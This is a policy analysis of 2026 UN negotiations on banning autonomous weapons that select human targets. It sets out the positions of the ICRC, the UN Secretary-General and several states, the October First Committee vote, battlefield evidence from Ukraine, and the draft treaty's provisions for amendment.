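The ban on unpredictable weapons rests on an objection that better technology could remove, because engineers may learn to build predictable ones. The ban on targeting people rests on both a technical objection and a moral one. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, said that a machine may fail to tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. She based this on "the technology we are seeing", so better software could resolve her concern. Guterres's objection would remain even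 then, since he called letting such weapons kill the crossing of "a moral red line".

The proposal would restrict armies less than a ban on all autonomous weapons. An army could still use a swarm against tanks, within limits, even though tanks have crews. But a person would have to choose the target whenever a drone hunts soldiers on foot, which is much of what small drones do in Ukraine. When governments banned blinding lasers, armies had other weapons for the same job. The obvious substitute for a drone that chooses its own targets is a remotely piloted one, but an enemy can jam the pilot's signal.

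Supporters of the ban also worry about uses outside ordinary battles. WGCU describes a swarm programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office fears armed groups and criminals will get such weapons unless states prohibit them. A ban on making and selling the weapons would give criminals fewer places to buy them, even though criminals would not obey a treaty themselves. The danger grows as the parts become cheaper, which is a reason not to delay a ban.

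### The case against an early ban

The United States set out the humanitarian case for autonomy in a 2018 working paper for the expert group. It argued that munitions can deactivate themselves before a civilian finds them, that software can give commanders a better estimate of who is near a target, and that weapons that home in precisely need fewer shots. Ronald Arkin had made a related argument for letting research continue.

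The claim is plausible, but the ICRC's ban would still allow most of these examples. A shell that disarms itself doesn't choose whom to kill, and neither does a program that counts people near a building. The argument is strong against banning autonomy in general, but it would need evidence that machines that select people as targets kill fewer civilians than soldiers do before it could count against a ban on those machines.

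At the September meeting, the American delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. The delegation wanted a mandate of several years and subgroups for technical questions. WGCU reported that by November the United States was proposing to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, which would let a state set a standard it could easily meet. These objections have little to do with timing.

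India's position is closest to Michael's. Its delegate said the technology is changing rapidly and that rules should keep pace with it, without stigmatising it or impeding legitimate research. India also stressed that countries face different threats. It asked for enough time to keep deliberating, and for a forum where states could compare how they apply the principles already agreed. A ban on one use would still allow most research, but India could reply that companies and engineers avoid a field once a treaty has banned part of it.

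China has long supported, in principle, a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expect. No sensible commander would want such a weapon. If a system must have all five features to fall under the ban, an off switch would exempt it, so China could sign such a treaty and keep building swarms. In September 2026, China welcomed the group's report and asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

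### How much support a treaty has

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. According to Løvold, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

Fewer states support firmer commitments. The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding. About 100 countries backed binding rules on a fairly short timetable in November, according to Khaama Press. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that had endorsed moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or about 55 percent of its members. Ukraine, which depends on drones to defend itself, was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, LB.ua reports, although this does not show that it would support a strict one.

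Singapore's delegate raised the main practical objection. Many countries would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", the delegate said, but it would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. A treaty without the great powers can still influence them in peacetime, and its supporters can point to landmines. Governments that were tired of the consensus rule negotiated the Ottawa Convention elsewhere, and WGCU notes that the United States, which never joined, still reduced its stockpile and over time stopped deploying mines. But such a treaty can also lose members when a threat grows. Five countries that border Russia began leaving the convention in 2025 because they wanted mines for their own defence.

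### Evidence from the battlefield

Reports conflict about whether armies already use fully autonomous weapons. WGCU says people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Both may be right, because a drone that can choose targets may still have a pilot who chooses them. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but it seldom shows whether a person approved the attack. Anews notes that public information often does not settle this question.

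There is better evidence for partial autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that software able to guide a Ukrainian drone through the end of its flight raised its chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The pilot still picks the target, and the software takes over when jamming would otherwise break the connection. This improvement explains why armies want more autonomy, but since pilots picked the targets, it does not show how often a machine would pick the wrong person.

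Ukrainian civilians have described drones hunting them as they went shopping or to school, and human pilots flew those drones. Human control protects people from a machine's mistakes but not from an operator who means to kill them. Full autonomy would not protect these civilians, since a commander who orders pilots to attack them could give a machine the same orders.

Testing the American claim about civilian harm would require comparing how many civilians are hit in piloted and autonomous attacks in similar fighting. No army appears to have published such a comparison, so the wars of 2025 and 2026 have shown that autonomy is useful but not whether it is safer for civilians.

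### What would make a treaty timely

American diplomats were calling a new treaty premature before 2020. "Premature" suggests that a treaty will be appropriate later, but none of the objectors has said when, and their conditions are hard to meet.

The American condition is agreement on how existing law applies and on when to review a modified weapon. Delegates could settle these legal questions while negotiating a treaty, though the United States can prolong the disagreement by withholding its consent. Singapore's condition is that the leading military powers take part, which depends on those powers and not on anything researchers might discover. India wants rules that keep pace with the technology. This is a reason to update the rules regularly, but using it as a reason to delay them could postpone them indefinitely, because the technology will keep changing.

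Supporters of a treaty think governments already know enough to negotiate one. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues, and Mexico said the group had clearly identified what needs regulating. This is a fair answer to the claim that the subject is too poorly understood to negotiate about, but a weaker answer to the American claim about civilian harm, which nobody has yet tested. A moral objection to targeting people, such as Guterres's, does not depend on test results. Supporters who object because of surrender and mistaken identity should be able to say what result would change their minds, and they have not done so either.

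### Provisions for change

The drafters tried to write rules that would not become obsolete. The definition mentions neither AI nor any other technology, and Nigeria's delegate called it "technologically neutral" in another United Nations transcript. The December draft applies the law of war to weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future". It also lets governments modify the definition later or exclude certain types of system, so they could add an exception for missile defence without renegotiating the rest of the text.

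The talks have made less progress on weapons that change after approval. The December draft would have required people to authorise any significant change a weapon made to its own mission, including through learning during an operation. It also called for a new review after major modifications. France and the United States listed reviews of modified weapons among the matters still to discuss. A software update can turn a supervised weapon into one that attacks without supervision, so under a treaty without such a rule, states might use a weapon in a form that no one had reviewed.

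Revising a protocol would be no easier than creating one unless governments changed how they make decisions. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider amendments or new protocols, and Panama suggested looking at this route. The 70 parties that favour negotiations are a majority, but such a conference would probably still work by consensus, so one state could block changes to an outdated rule, just as it can now block a new one. A state that could no longer accept the rule could withdraw with a year's notice, but if it was at war when the year ended, it would stay bound until the fighting was over.

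The convention's members also meet about every five years to review how it is working, which would be a natural time to check a protocol against new technology. The November conference was supposed to review the existing rules, but Anews reports that disagreements over procedure prevented the review.
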